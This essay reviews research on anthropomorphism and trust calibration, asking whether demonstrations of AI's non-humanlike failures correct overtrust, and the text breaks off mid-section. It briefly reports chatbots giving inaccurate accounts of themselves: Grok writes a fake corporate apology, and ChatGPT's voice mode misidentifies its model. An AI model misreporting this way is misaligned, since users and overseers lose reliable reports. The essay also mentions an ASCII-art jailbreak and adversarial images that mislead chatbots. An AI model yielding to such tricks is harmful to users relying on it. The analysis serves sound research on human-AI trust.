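# Whether showing people AI's non-humanlike failures corrects anthropomorphic overtrust

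## Anthropomorphism, overtrust and failures no person would make

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as understanding, intention or feeling, to something that is not human. People do it with ships, pets and the weather, mostly without harm. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language, make it very easy, and it can be harmful because someone who thinks of a chatbot as a sort of person may trust it with things that a person could do but the chatbot cannot. One proposed remedy is to show people mistakes that no competent person would make, such as miscounting the letters in a common word. Researchers and commentators disagree about how this affects trust, partly because the word "trust" is used loosely.

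### Seeing a person in the program

In January 2026 several large news outlets reported that xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, had admitted to lapses in its safeguards after Grok generated sexualised images of women and girls. The company had issued no such statement. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) traced the story to a post that Grok generated after a user asked it for a heartfelt apology. The post mentioned a review at xAI, which Grok could not have investigated. A month later, lawyers for publishers suing Google wrote in their complaint that Google's chatbot Gemini had "confirmed" that a certain novel was in its training data. A human author's admission of having read a book is good evidence, but on the usual account of how such systems work, Gemini has no access to its training data and so cannot check what it contains.

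Neither case is a clear example of anthropomorphism. The reporters may have been misled more by the post's official look than by any belief that Grok felt sorry, and the law firm replied that it also had long word-for-word extracts from the books. Still, both mistakes make sense only if the people who made them treated the program's output as testimony.

Anthropomorphism in this sense happens in the person who looks at the machine. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes it from the features that invite it. The paper starts from a much-cited 2007 definition by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, in which people imbue nonhuman agents with "humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions, and emotions", and stresses that the user does the imbuing. It uses "anthropomimesis" for what designers build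 in, such as a face, a voice, a name or the word "I". Those features are called "human-like cues" here. Either can occur without the other. People anthropomorphise machines with no human-like cues, and a machine with too many of them can strike people as fake.

Developers do not design all the cues that lead people to anthropomorphize AI. *AI Automatons*, a 2025 paper on systems that imitate people, points out that until recently only humans used language, so fluent text alone can make a system seem human. A company could drop the friendly name and the synthetic voice, and its product would still write like a person. A demonstration of failure leaves the cues in place and is meant to change the belief instead.

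### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is behavior, such as leaving the autopilot on, following the advice or handing over the task. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. Jim Everett, a psychologist whom Ball interviewed, observes that people who know chatbots are unreliable get lulled into using them anyway, because the answers are good enough for quite a few tasks. A questionnaire about trust would not detect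 these people's reliance.

Calibration is the match between someone's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust above that level. Lee and See call trust below it "distrust", but "undertrust" is clearer because it need not involve suspicion. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) name the corresponding errors in behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, so a proposal to make people notice errors can also drive them away from a useful machine.

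Trust can also match a system's overall reliability without matching the reliability of any of its functions. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 percent of translations and 60 percent of legal citations right. If someone uses it equally for both, it is right 77.5 percent of the time overall. A user who expects about that rate from everything it produces will trust the citations too much and the translations too little. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, which means following the capability of each function or mode separately. A related quality, resolution, is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

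A remedy for overtrust should lower trust only in the tasks where users trust the AI too much. If a user overtrusts its citations and undertrusts its translations, a demonstration that lowers trust in both will reduce the first problem and worsen the second, and an average across the two tasks would hide this.

### Mental models and jagged ability

To judge how far to trust each of a system's functions, a person needs a mental model, which is a working picture of what the system can do and how it behaves. A crude model is enough for a lift or a dishwasher, but it is harder to form a good one of a language model, the part of a chatbot that generates the text. Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of writing to predict which piece of text comes next, and users can see little from the outside that shows which tasks it does reliably. Many users rely instead on what they know about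 other people, and expect the system to struggle with the same tasks a person would.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why experience with human error is a poor guide to the errors of language models. People make mistakes mostly at the edge of what they know. Their mistakes cluster, so one error in calculus makes others likely, and they get worse with fatigue. People who make mistakes in calculus will also often admit that they don't know it. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors don't cluster and are stated as confidently as correct answers. Their point about clustering is too strong as a general claim, since some failures do cluster around particular kinds of task, such as letter counting, but experience with people wouldn't lead anyone to expect those clusters.

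This unevenness is commonly called jaggedness. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes leading systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. This was true in February 2026, but the specific weaknesses change quickly.

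Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats jaggedness as a problem of information. Users see a general signal of quality, such as a benchmark score, but they need to know how reliable the system is on their particular task. Gans compares the system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with planks that sag between them. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20 percent of the way on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate 6 metres would be right to stay off, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. Doubling the number of pylons improves the system everywhere by cutting the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but it leaves the system just as uneven, because the walker still spends 80 percent of the way on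 the longer spans.

The formal version places tasks along a line. For a task *x* between two known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*), which is zero at the known points and largest midway between them. If the known points are scattered at random, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

This is a theoretical model with no data behind it, and real users do not pick tasks at random; they bring the ones they expect to work. The model is useful here because what Gans calls a reliability map is close to what a good mental model of a chatbot would be. A failure demonstration shows the user one unreliable task on that map, and in his model the user also learns something about neighbouring tasks. But a viewer who sees a letter-counting error may not know which tasks are its neighbours. People see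 spelling and essay writing as close to letter counting, though they may be far from it for the machine.

### Three kinds of odd failure

A non-humanlike failure is an error that a person of comparable apparent ability would be very unlikely to make. Apparent ability is part of the definition because nobody is surprised when a pocket calculator cannot write a sonnet. The examples people cite fall into three kinds.

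Some are failures at things people find easy. Letter counting is the famous one, and counting objects in a picture belongs with it.

Other failures come from misreading a request in a way no person would. For example, a chatbot might recommend walking to a nearby car wash to a user who wants to wash their car. Walking is sensible advice for a short distance, but the user needs to bring the car. Schneier and Sanders mention chatbots that told people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza. They also report that some models answered dangerous questions when someone drew the words as pictures made of keyboard characters, a trick that would not work on a human expert.

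In the remaining kind of failure, a system makes an error because of a change that people cannot see or would ignore. Researchers call an input deliberately constructed to cause such an error an adversarial example.

The line between humanlike and non-humanlike failures is not sharp. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer a great deal, but Schneier and Sanders note that the wording of an opinion poll also affects people's answers. They suggest that some models' tendency to lose track of the middle of a long document may be humanlike too. A failure can seem odder than it is when the viewer overestimates people.

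### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In the summer of 2024, miscounting the r's in "strawberry" became the internet's stock example of a foolish AI. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, includes a typical exchange from that August. ChatGPT answered that the word has two r's. The user spelled it out and counted three. ChatGPT praised the user's clever way of splitting the word but still answered two.

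The usual explanation is tokenisation. Before text reaches the model, separate software cuts it into tokens, which are frequent strings of letters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) gives the example of "strawberry" split into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model therefore receives three numbers instead of the ten letters a person would count. To answer correctly, it must have learned from its training text how each token is spelled, and it must then add up the r's (none in "st", one in "raw", two in "berry"). Text seldom spells out its own words, so the model has had few direct examples to learn from.

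How much of the failure tokenization explains is less settled than the popular account suggests. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models on questions about the letters in strings of four to ten characters. The best model, GPT-4o from 2024, counted a given letter correctly 89 percent of the time, and the seven averaged 77 percent. Those scores are better than Yank-Jacobs's recollection that most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half of the time, though short words raise the scores. Accuracy barely correlated with the number of tokens in the word (an average of −0.05). It correlated more strongly with word length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31), with more errors on longer words and on letters that occurred more often. "Strawberry" is long and has three r's, both of which make an error more likely.

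*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) finds a much larger role for tokens. It tested eight fairly small models that anyone can download, and asked for the length of a string, a different task from counting one letter in it. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7 percent for words of one token to 46.2 percent for words of six or more. With reasoning on, it fell from 100 to 75 percent. Longer words tend to have more tokens, so length alone could explain these drops. A stronger test compared English words with random strings of matched length. Tokenisers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English, and the models measured the random strings more accurately. If unfamiliarity were the problem, they should have done worse on them. Tokenisation probably hides letters, which does the most harm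 when a task requires every letter in the string, and errors in keeping count probably account for a good part of the remaining mistakes.

The original question is no longer a useful test of the best models. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models answered it correctly when asked directly, and presents evidence that developers had trained some of them on it. In November 2025, leading models still made mistakes on slight variants, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. These examples were hand-picked from a few attempts, so they show that errors occurred but not how often. Progress also varied by product. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still gave two r's, while Claude, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave three. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, accuracy on string length within one model family rose from 70 percent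 for the smallest version to 96 percent for the largest.

The public still sees AI slips, often made by something other than a company's best model. In September 2026, a video spread in which ChatGPT's voice mode said "seventeen" has three e's, spelled the word correctly, and still gave the wrong count. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that the voice mode also identified its underlying model as GPT-6. According to an OpenAI employee, it was running an older model that could have passed the question to a stronger one but didn't. The clip was therefore misleading as evidence about GPT-6, but it did show a real failure of the voice mode, which is what many people talk to.

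### An image changed by amounts too small to see

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the photograph too slightly for any viewer to notice. According to OpenAI's account of the case, a leading image classifier at the time then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

A classifier receives an image as a long list of numbers, several for each pixel. It multiplies these by weights and adds up the results, repeating this through many layers, then picks the label with the highest score. Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether slightly raising or lowering each number in the list would make the classifier more wrong. They then changed every number by the same tiny amount in that direction. For the panda, the change was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary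 image file can record.

Such small changes matter because there are many of them, all pushing the score the same way. If the image has *n* numbers, the weights have an average size of *m* and the step is *ε*, the score shifts by *ε* × *m* × *n*. With 100,000 numbers, an average weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, the shift is 7, which could easily overturn a decision, though no single number has moved by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less because its ups and downs mostly cancel, which is why ordinary camera noise does not make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with a larger step that people could see but that left the digits easy to read, the method drove one simple classifier's error rate to 99.9 percent. Training another network on altered images cut its error rate on them from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

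Newer systems share those classifiers' weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that subtly altered images still mislead current chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while users assume the system sees what they see. Anyone can check a miscounted word, but a doctored photograph looks normal, so a user may have no reason to doubt a confident answer about it unless somebody explains the trick.

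### The remedy as a chain

The case for showing people such failures depends on four steps. First, the viewer notices the failure and recognises it as one. Second, the failure makes the viewer less inclined to think the system works like a person. Third, the viewer trusts the system less in the areas where they had trusted it too much. Fourth, the viewer acts differently, for example by checking a citation or leaving a decision to a person.

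The second step is difficult because the same clip of a chatbot miscounting the r's in "strawberry" can support two conclusions. The mistake startles only viewers who already judge the machine by human standards, since a person who could not count three r's would be unfit for almost any office job. Viewers who keep that standard will conclude that the chatbot is stupid. For the remedy to work, they have to drop it and conclude that the chatbot is different from a person, strong in some areas and weak in others that have to be learned one by one. The third step requires functional specificity, which a single striking example does little to teach. The last step is complicated by Lee and See's point that reliance depends on time, effort and much else besides trust.

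There are four views of what demonstrations do, each based on different assumptions about this chain. The optimistic view is that the chain holds, and people who see failures no person would make adjust their trust to better match the system's reliability. A second view is that viewers overcorrect and stop trusting the system even for work it does well. A third is that people notice the failure but go on trusting the system, or at least relying on it, as before. The fourth is that odd failures reveal so little about ability on other tasks that a viewer who draws any general lesson from them is likely to be misled.

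## The view that seeing failures corrects overtrust

On the optimistic view, people overtrust AI largely because they lack evidence of its failures, and seeing a failure supplies that evidence. People who use a good system mostly see it succeed, and a run of successes is weak evidence about how often it fails. A system that is right 90 percent of the time will still give ten correct answers in a row about 35 percent of the time, so a user who has seen only those ten answers can't tell it apart from a system that almost never errs.

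Overtrust grows with habit. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two feedback loops. In the positive loop, good advice from a machine raises the user's trust, so they check it less. Because nothing goes wrong, they come to see checking as wasted effort and do even less of it. In the negative loop, a failure lowers the user's trust and they start checking more again. Until the user meets a failure, only the positive loop operates.

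Psychologists call the result automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because one assumes it works. A related term, automation bias, means relying on a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. It can lead to an omission error, where the user misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or a commission error, where the user follows wrong advice. For example, a lawyer who asks a chatbot to list the risks in a contract and looks for no others may make an omission error, while one who files a citation the chatbot invented has made a commission error.

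### Warning people and letting them find out

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared the effects of warning people that an automated aid could fail and letting them see it fail. They used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature in a cabin within limits. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. Operators could check the aid against the raw readings, but each reading took a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds. The operators also had two small side tasks to keep up with, and checking took time away from those.

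Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this system and later excluded one. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly throughout training for half of them. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew about the misses. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

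When the aid first missed a fault after training, 80 percent of the students who had only been told it could fail missed the fault too, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had seen it miss faults in training. The students who had seen misses had also looked up readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute against 14. Three faults later the aid missed another one, and only 22.2 percent of the warned group overlooked it, close to the 18.2 percent in the other group. The warned students seem to have learned from a single real failure what they had not learned from the warning. The groups were very small (18.2 percent is two people out of eleven), but chance does not easily explain the gap at the first miss.

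The improvement was limited to the function that had failed. Both groups checked about 60 percent of the relevant readings before they accepted a diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of the students followed it, and the training had no effect on whether they did. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the Berlin group that found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system any more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong.

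This mostly supports the optimistic view. The students were less complacent about the function that had failed and treated the other as before, which is the functional specificity that Lee and See asked for. But it also means that trainers have to show people a failure of every function, as Bahner and colleagues recommend. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, whereas a chatbot has no agreed list of functions. It also presents its letter counting and its legal research in the same window and the same confident prose, so users have less to help them distinguish the two.

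### What lasts after a failure

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a later version of the simulation to study what people do after a failure. They warned all 88 engineering students that the aid was imperfect. For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the very first fault. It then got either five or twenty diagnoses right before making a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one.

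In the groups that worked through twenty correct diagnoses, students who had seen an early failure looked up 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. The early failure sharply lowered their trust ratings. Their trust took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking at close to the maximum rate for the whole two hours. A safety trainer would hope for this separation between trust in the aid and reliance on it.

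If success makes people careless, a longer run of correct diagnoses should lead to more errors, but the experiment did not find this. Among the students who had seen no earlier failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. The difference could easily be chance, and trust ratings did rise over the longer run. Still, the experiment gives good support to the negative loop and very little to the idea that the positive loop changes behaviour. Two hours may be too short to show such a change, since Manzey and colleagues point out that these effects usually develop over months and years of real work.

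### Why one failure outweighs several successes

The sharp drop and slow recovery in Berlin are typical. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick which of two pictures they had seen before, gave them a recommendation from an automated aid, let them choose again, and told them whether their final answer was right. After each of 40 rounds, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, depending on how the participant had done, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. When participants chose the right picture both before and after the advice, their trust rose 1.2 points if the aid was right and fell 3.7 if it was wrong, so about three correct recommendations would offset one wrong one.

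*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) shows a similar imbalance in construction tasks. Trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot delivered materials successfully, then fell to 57.0 when it failed. The robot also displayed a happy face after its success, which may account for some of the rise.

This imbalance can reflect good reasoning, although psychologists often describe it as a bias. Suppose a user doesn't know whether an aid is right 95 percent of the time or 70 percent. The better aid is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, times as likely to give a correct answer, and the worse one is 0.30/0.05, or 6, times as likely to give a wrong answer. The user would need about six correct answers to cancel one error, because 1.36 to the sixth power is a little over 6. When the question is whether a system is excellent or merely decent, its errors are therefore much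 more informative than its successes.

The final trust ratings in Yang and colleagues' experiment also look encouraging, because people who had seen more failures trusted the aid less. After the last round, average trust was 57 among participants whose aid was right 70 percent of the time, 74 among those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, and 82 among those whose aid was right 90 percent of the time. A trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy, so the closeness of the numbers may be a coincidence.

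Another of their findings gives less support to the case for demonstrations. People penalized an error less when it did them no harm. They took off 5.0 points when bad advice led them to abandon a right answer and 3.7 when they ignored it and stayed right. A miscounted letter in "strawberry" does the viewer no harm, so it may lower trust less than a wrong answer the viewer had acted on.

### Confident errors

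Chatbots do particular damage to trust when they state wrong answers confidently. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers. For the control group, the AI's confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy throughout. For another group, it was a fair guide for the first ten questions, then the AI gave five wrong answers with high confidence, and for the remaining 45 its confidence was a fair guide again.

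Those five answers had a lasting effect. The group that had seen the confident errors bet 5 cents on average and judged 78 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89 percent in the control group. In a further test with different numbers of confident errors, people who had seen five of them judged the answers after question 40 nearly as well as the control group (90 percent correct against 92) but still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). A single confident error had no statistically clear effect on bets. One more error may have affected people less than it did the Berlin students because the simulated AI was wrong about 30 percent of the time anyway, while the students' aid was nearly always right.

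This experiment only partly supports the optimistic view. It shows that confident errors make people more cautious and that the caution lasts. But participants remained cautious after the AI's accuracy had recovered, and they earned about 4.0 cents a question after the errors, compared with 5.2 in the control group. They had no way to know that the AI had improved. Their distrust was also less specific than in Berlin. When the AI made confident errors in only one subject, either mathematics or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

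People do better when they can learn the AI's fault. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence and predicted whether its answer was correct. Depending on the condition, the AI was overconfident, underconfident, or more confident when it was less accurate. Participants improved with practice in every condition, even the last.

### The failure has to be visible as a failure

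In all of these experiments, participants were told, or could find out, when the machine was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how important this information is. The researchers asked people difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. Some participants had a chatbot with a perfect record and others had one that had been wrong every time.

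When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded participants 48 percent of the time, and the reliable one was no more persuasive, at 38 percent. Participants who got no feedback encountered just as many failures but didn't recognise them.

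This is the best recent evidence for the optimistic view, and unlike the Berlin experiments, it comes from conversations with a chatbot. Reliance was high from the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so people seem to have arrived with too much trust rather than built it up from a run of successes. Feedback did not fully correct this overtrust. In the first experiment, with 123 students, a chatbot that had been wrong in two of its first four conversations still persuaded people to accept false answers more often than chance.

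Demonstrations have an advantage over everyday use because people who are shown a letter-counting error know that the answer is wrong. In everyday use, a false citation looks just like a real one, so a user can come across dozens without learning that the AI gets citations wrong.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Manzey, who worked on all of the Berlin experiments, also co-wrote a review that seems to contradict them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice" and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It traces both to attention. People become complacent when they have to divide their attention among several tasks, and knowing that a machine can fail doesn't give them more attention for monitoring it.

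The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The Berlin students all received instructions, and these failed for most of the warned group in 2008, as the review would predict. Experiencing failures worked better, but it reduced errors without preventing them, and only for the function that had failed. Manzey and colleagues evidently saw no contradiction, because their 2012 paper refers to the review when it suggests including failures in operators' training. The results of Reichenbach and colleagues count against the review only on a less natural reading, in which "training" covers exposure to failures and "prevented" means that errors became much rarer.

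The emphasis on attention does point to a weakness in the remedy. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, 18 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had looked up every reading needed to show it was wrong. In the experiment with 88 students, 5 people did the same, and 4 of the 5 couldn't correctly report what they had just looked at. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a citation may click on every link from then on and still not notice when the page is about something else.

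### Ordinary failures and other people's failures

None of these studies chose its failures for being non-humanlike. A tired technician could also miss an alarm or mistake a leaking valve for a blocked one. The Berlin aid didn't hold conversations, and the students may never have thought of it as humanlike. The studies therefore support the later steps of the chain, in which people trust a system less where it has failed and act differently, but they don't test whether odd failures make people less inclined to see a machine as human. They also suggest that a failure may not need to be odd to change what people do, since ordinary errors in the task were enough.

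The trainees also met the failures in their own work, whereas most people see a chatbot's failures in someone else's screenshot. These viewers fall somewhere between the students who had only heard a warning and those who had learned from experience. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about the false statements that language models make up, comes closer to this situation because it showed participants an example. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49 percent said not at all, 20 percent reported a minor fall and 31 percent a significant one. These figures describe self-reported trust and don't measure reliance. Some of those whose trust fell the most hadn't known about the problem and seem to have lost their trust when they saw the example. One said that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure, and another wondered about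 giving up ChatGPT.

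## The view that odd failures make people trust AI too little

Someone who stops using a chatbot altogether because it invents facts may well be overreacting, since it could still be good at translating or summarising. Some researchers think that non-humanlike failures are especially likely to cause this overreaction. On their account, people judge the machine as they would a person who made the same mistake, conclude that it is bad at everything, and stop using it for work it does well. If these researchers are right, a demonstration meant to correct anthropomorphism lowers trust only because viewers are still anthropomorphising.

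### Judging machines by what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) sets out the most exact version of this account. It defines human projection as assuming that whatever predicts how well humans do a task also predicts how well an AI does it. If most people find a maths problem hard, someone who projects expects an AI to struggle with it too. They also expect a parenting chatbot to understand any question that a parent would understand.

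Dreyfuss and Raux start their theory with what they call the ability model, which describes how people judge each other and how examiners score tests. Each agent has a single level of ability in a subject, *θ*, and each task has a difficulty, *δ*. The agent's chance of success, *p*(*θ*, *δ*), rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

A further condition determines how much each result reveals. Take a strong agent with ability *θ*′ and a weak one with ability *θ*. As tasks get harder, the ratio of their chances of success, *p*(*θ*′, *δ*)/*p*(*θ*, *δ*), goes up, so success on a hard task is good evidence of high ability. As tasks get easier, the ratio of their chances of failure, (1 − *p*(*θ*′, *δ*))/(1 − *p*(*θ*, *δ*)), goes down. A strong agent almost never fails an easy task and a weak one sometimes does, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability. (The February 2025 version of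 the paper prints the inequality for failures the wrong way round, but its predictions need the direction given here, which also holds in the logistic models that examiners commonly use.)

None of this is a mistake when the agent is a person. Projection occurs when people apply the model to an AI and use the wrong difficulties. If a task has difficulty *h* for humans and *a* for the AI, someone who projects estimates its difficulty for the AI as *λh* + (1 − *λ*)*a*, where *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). Suppose that counting letters has a difficulty of 2 out of 100 for people and 60 for a chatbot. A user with a *λ* of 0.75 will estimate the chatbot's difficulty as 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 60 = 16.5, and will be surprised when it gets the count wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux derive *λ* from how little people know about what is difficult for an AI. The less someone knows, the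 more sense it makes for them to rely on what is difficult for people.

### What one easy failure does to a belief

Suppose a user thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that a system is able and 0.2 that it is weak. From experience with people, the user expects an able agent to fail 5 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones, and a weak agent to fail 40 percent of easy tasks and 90 percent of hard ones. The system then fails an easy task. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is able falls to

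(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.12 ≈ 0.33.

If it had failed a hard task instead, the probability would have fallen only to 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. A user who ignores how hard tasks are for humans might expect an able system to fail 20 percent of tasks, easy or hard, and a weak one to fail 60 percent. For this user, the probability falls to 0.16 / 0.28, or about 0.57, whichever task the system failed.

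Failing an easy task also lowers the projecting user's trust in the system on tasks it hasn't tried yet. Before the failure, this user gave the system a 50 percent chance of solving a hard task (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). Afterwards they give it about 27 percent, and would rather give the task to a person who succeeds 40 percent of the time. The user who ignores human difficulty still gives the system a 63 percent chance.

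Both users apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in the failure rates they put into it. If the AI fails about as often on tasks people find easy as on tasks they find hard, a failure on an easy task reveals no more about its ability than a failure on a hard one. The projecting user is then too pessimistic after a failure on an easy task and a little too optimistic after a failure on a hard one. If the AI's failures do follow human difficulty, the projecting user is right and the other user ignores useful information. So the argument depends on how the particular AI's failures are distributed, which we can't learn from a theory of human psychology.

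By the same arithmetic, a success leads to overtrust. In the example, solving a hard task raises the projecting user's belief from 0.8 to 0.96, whereas solving an easy one raises it only to 0.86. A user who has heard about an AI winning a mathematics medal may therefore trust it too much with simple jobs. Showing that user an AI miscounting the letters in a word would help correct this overtrust, but it would also lower their deserved trust in the AI's mathematics.

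All of this assumes that people think of an AI as having one general level of ability, and there is some evidence that they do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still expected this after seeing evidence against it.

### Predicting ChatGPT's marks in mathematics

To test whether people project human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. Then they gave every problem to the version of ChatGPT 3.5 available in August 2023. It answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty,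 so human difficulty did not predict this system's failures on these problems.

The researchers asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done on the problems, and 911 people to predict how ChatGPT had done. Participants tried ten problems themselves, estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had got each one right, and earned small payments for accuracy. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 percent of the easiest problems and 65 percent of the hardest. For every 10-point increase in difficulty for humans, predictions fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and by 6.7 for people. Part of that gap may come from a belief that machines are better at maths, since the most optimistic tenth of those who judged people lowered their predictions at a similar rate to those who judged ChatGPT.

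On average, people's predictions for ChatGPT were close to correct, at 80 percent against a true 82 percent. They trusted ChatGPT too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones, but the average alone would make them look well calibrated.

The next stage tested how people learn from a failure, with 231 participants judging a person and 809 judging ChatGPT. Each participant estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had solved a hard problem. The researchers then revealed a success or failure on another problem, either very easy or very hard, and participants revised their estimates. As the theory predicts, a failure lowered the estimates more when the revealed problem was easy, and a success raised them more when it was hard.

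For failures by ChatGPT, though, the effect was modest. The easy and hard problems it failed were about 68 points apart in human difficulty, and each point changed the revision by 0.076 points, so people lost about 5 percentage points more confidence after an easy failure than after a hard one. The same calculation gives about 11 points for failures by people and about 13 for ChatGPT's successes. In this experiment, people were more inclined to be overimpressed by a hard success than to overreact to an easy mistake.

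Dreyfuss and Raux suggest a reason the effect of failures may look too small here. People may predict performance on one problem directly from performance on similar problems, as well as from a general idea of ability. Participants always predicted performance on a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

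ChatGPT 3.5's flat 82 percent on school maths does not describes systems that have since reached Olympiad gold-medal standard. The results about people may last longer, because the participants' habit of judgement did not depend on that version of ChatGPT. The habit also extends beyond judgements of difficulty. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project their own choices onto generative AI about as strongly as onto other people, but predict the AI's choices much less accurately. Some mismatch also persists between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, still call such systems jagged, and argue that mental models carried over from human teamwork misdescribe them. How badly human projection misleads someone today depends on the system and the task.

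### Equally useless answers about car seats

Unlike maths problems, most questions that people ask chatbots don't have right answers or known difficulties. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore ran a second test with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey compares a parent's question with a list of prepared questions and shows the answer to the closest match. The website's staff have checked all the answers, so when Dewey fails, it gives a good answer to a question the parent didn't ask.

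Some of Dewey's misunderstandings are odder than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain whether to install the seat in the front or back of the car, or it might discuss the best brand of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but a distracted person might conceivably give the first.

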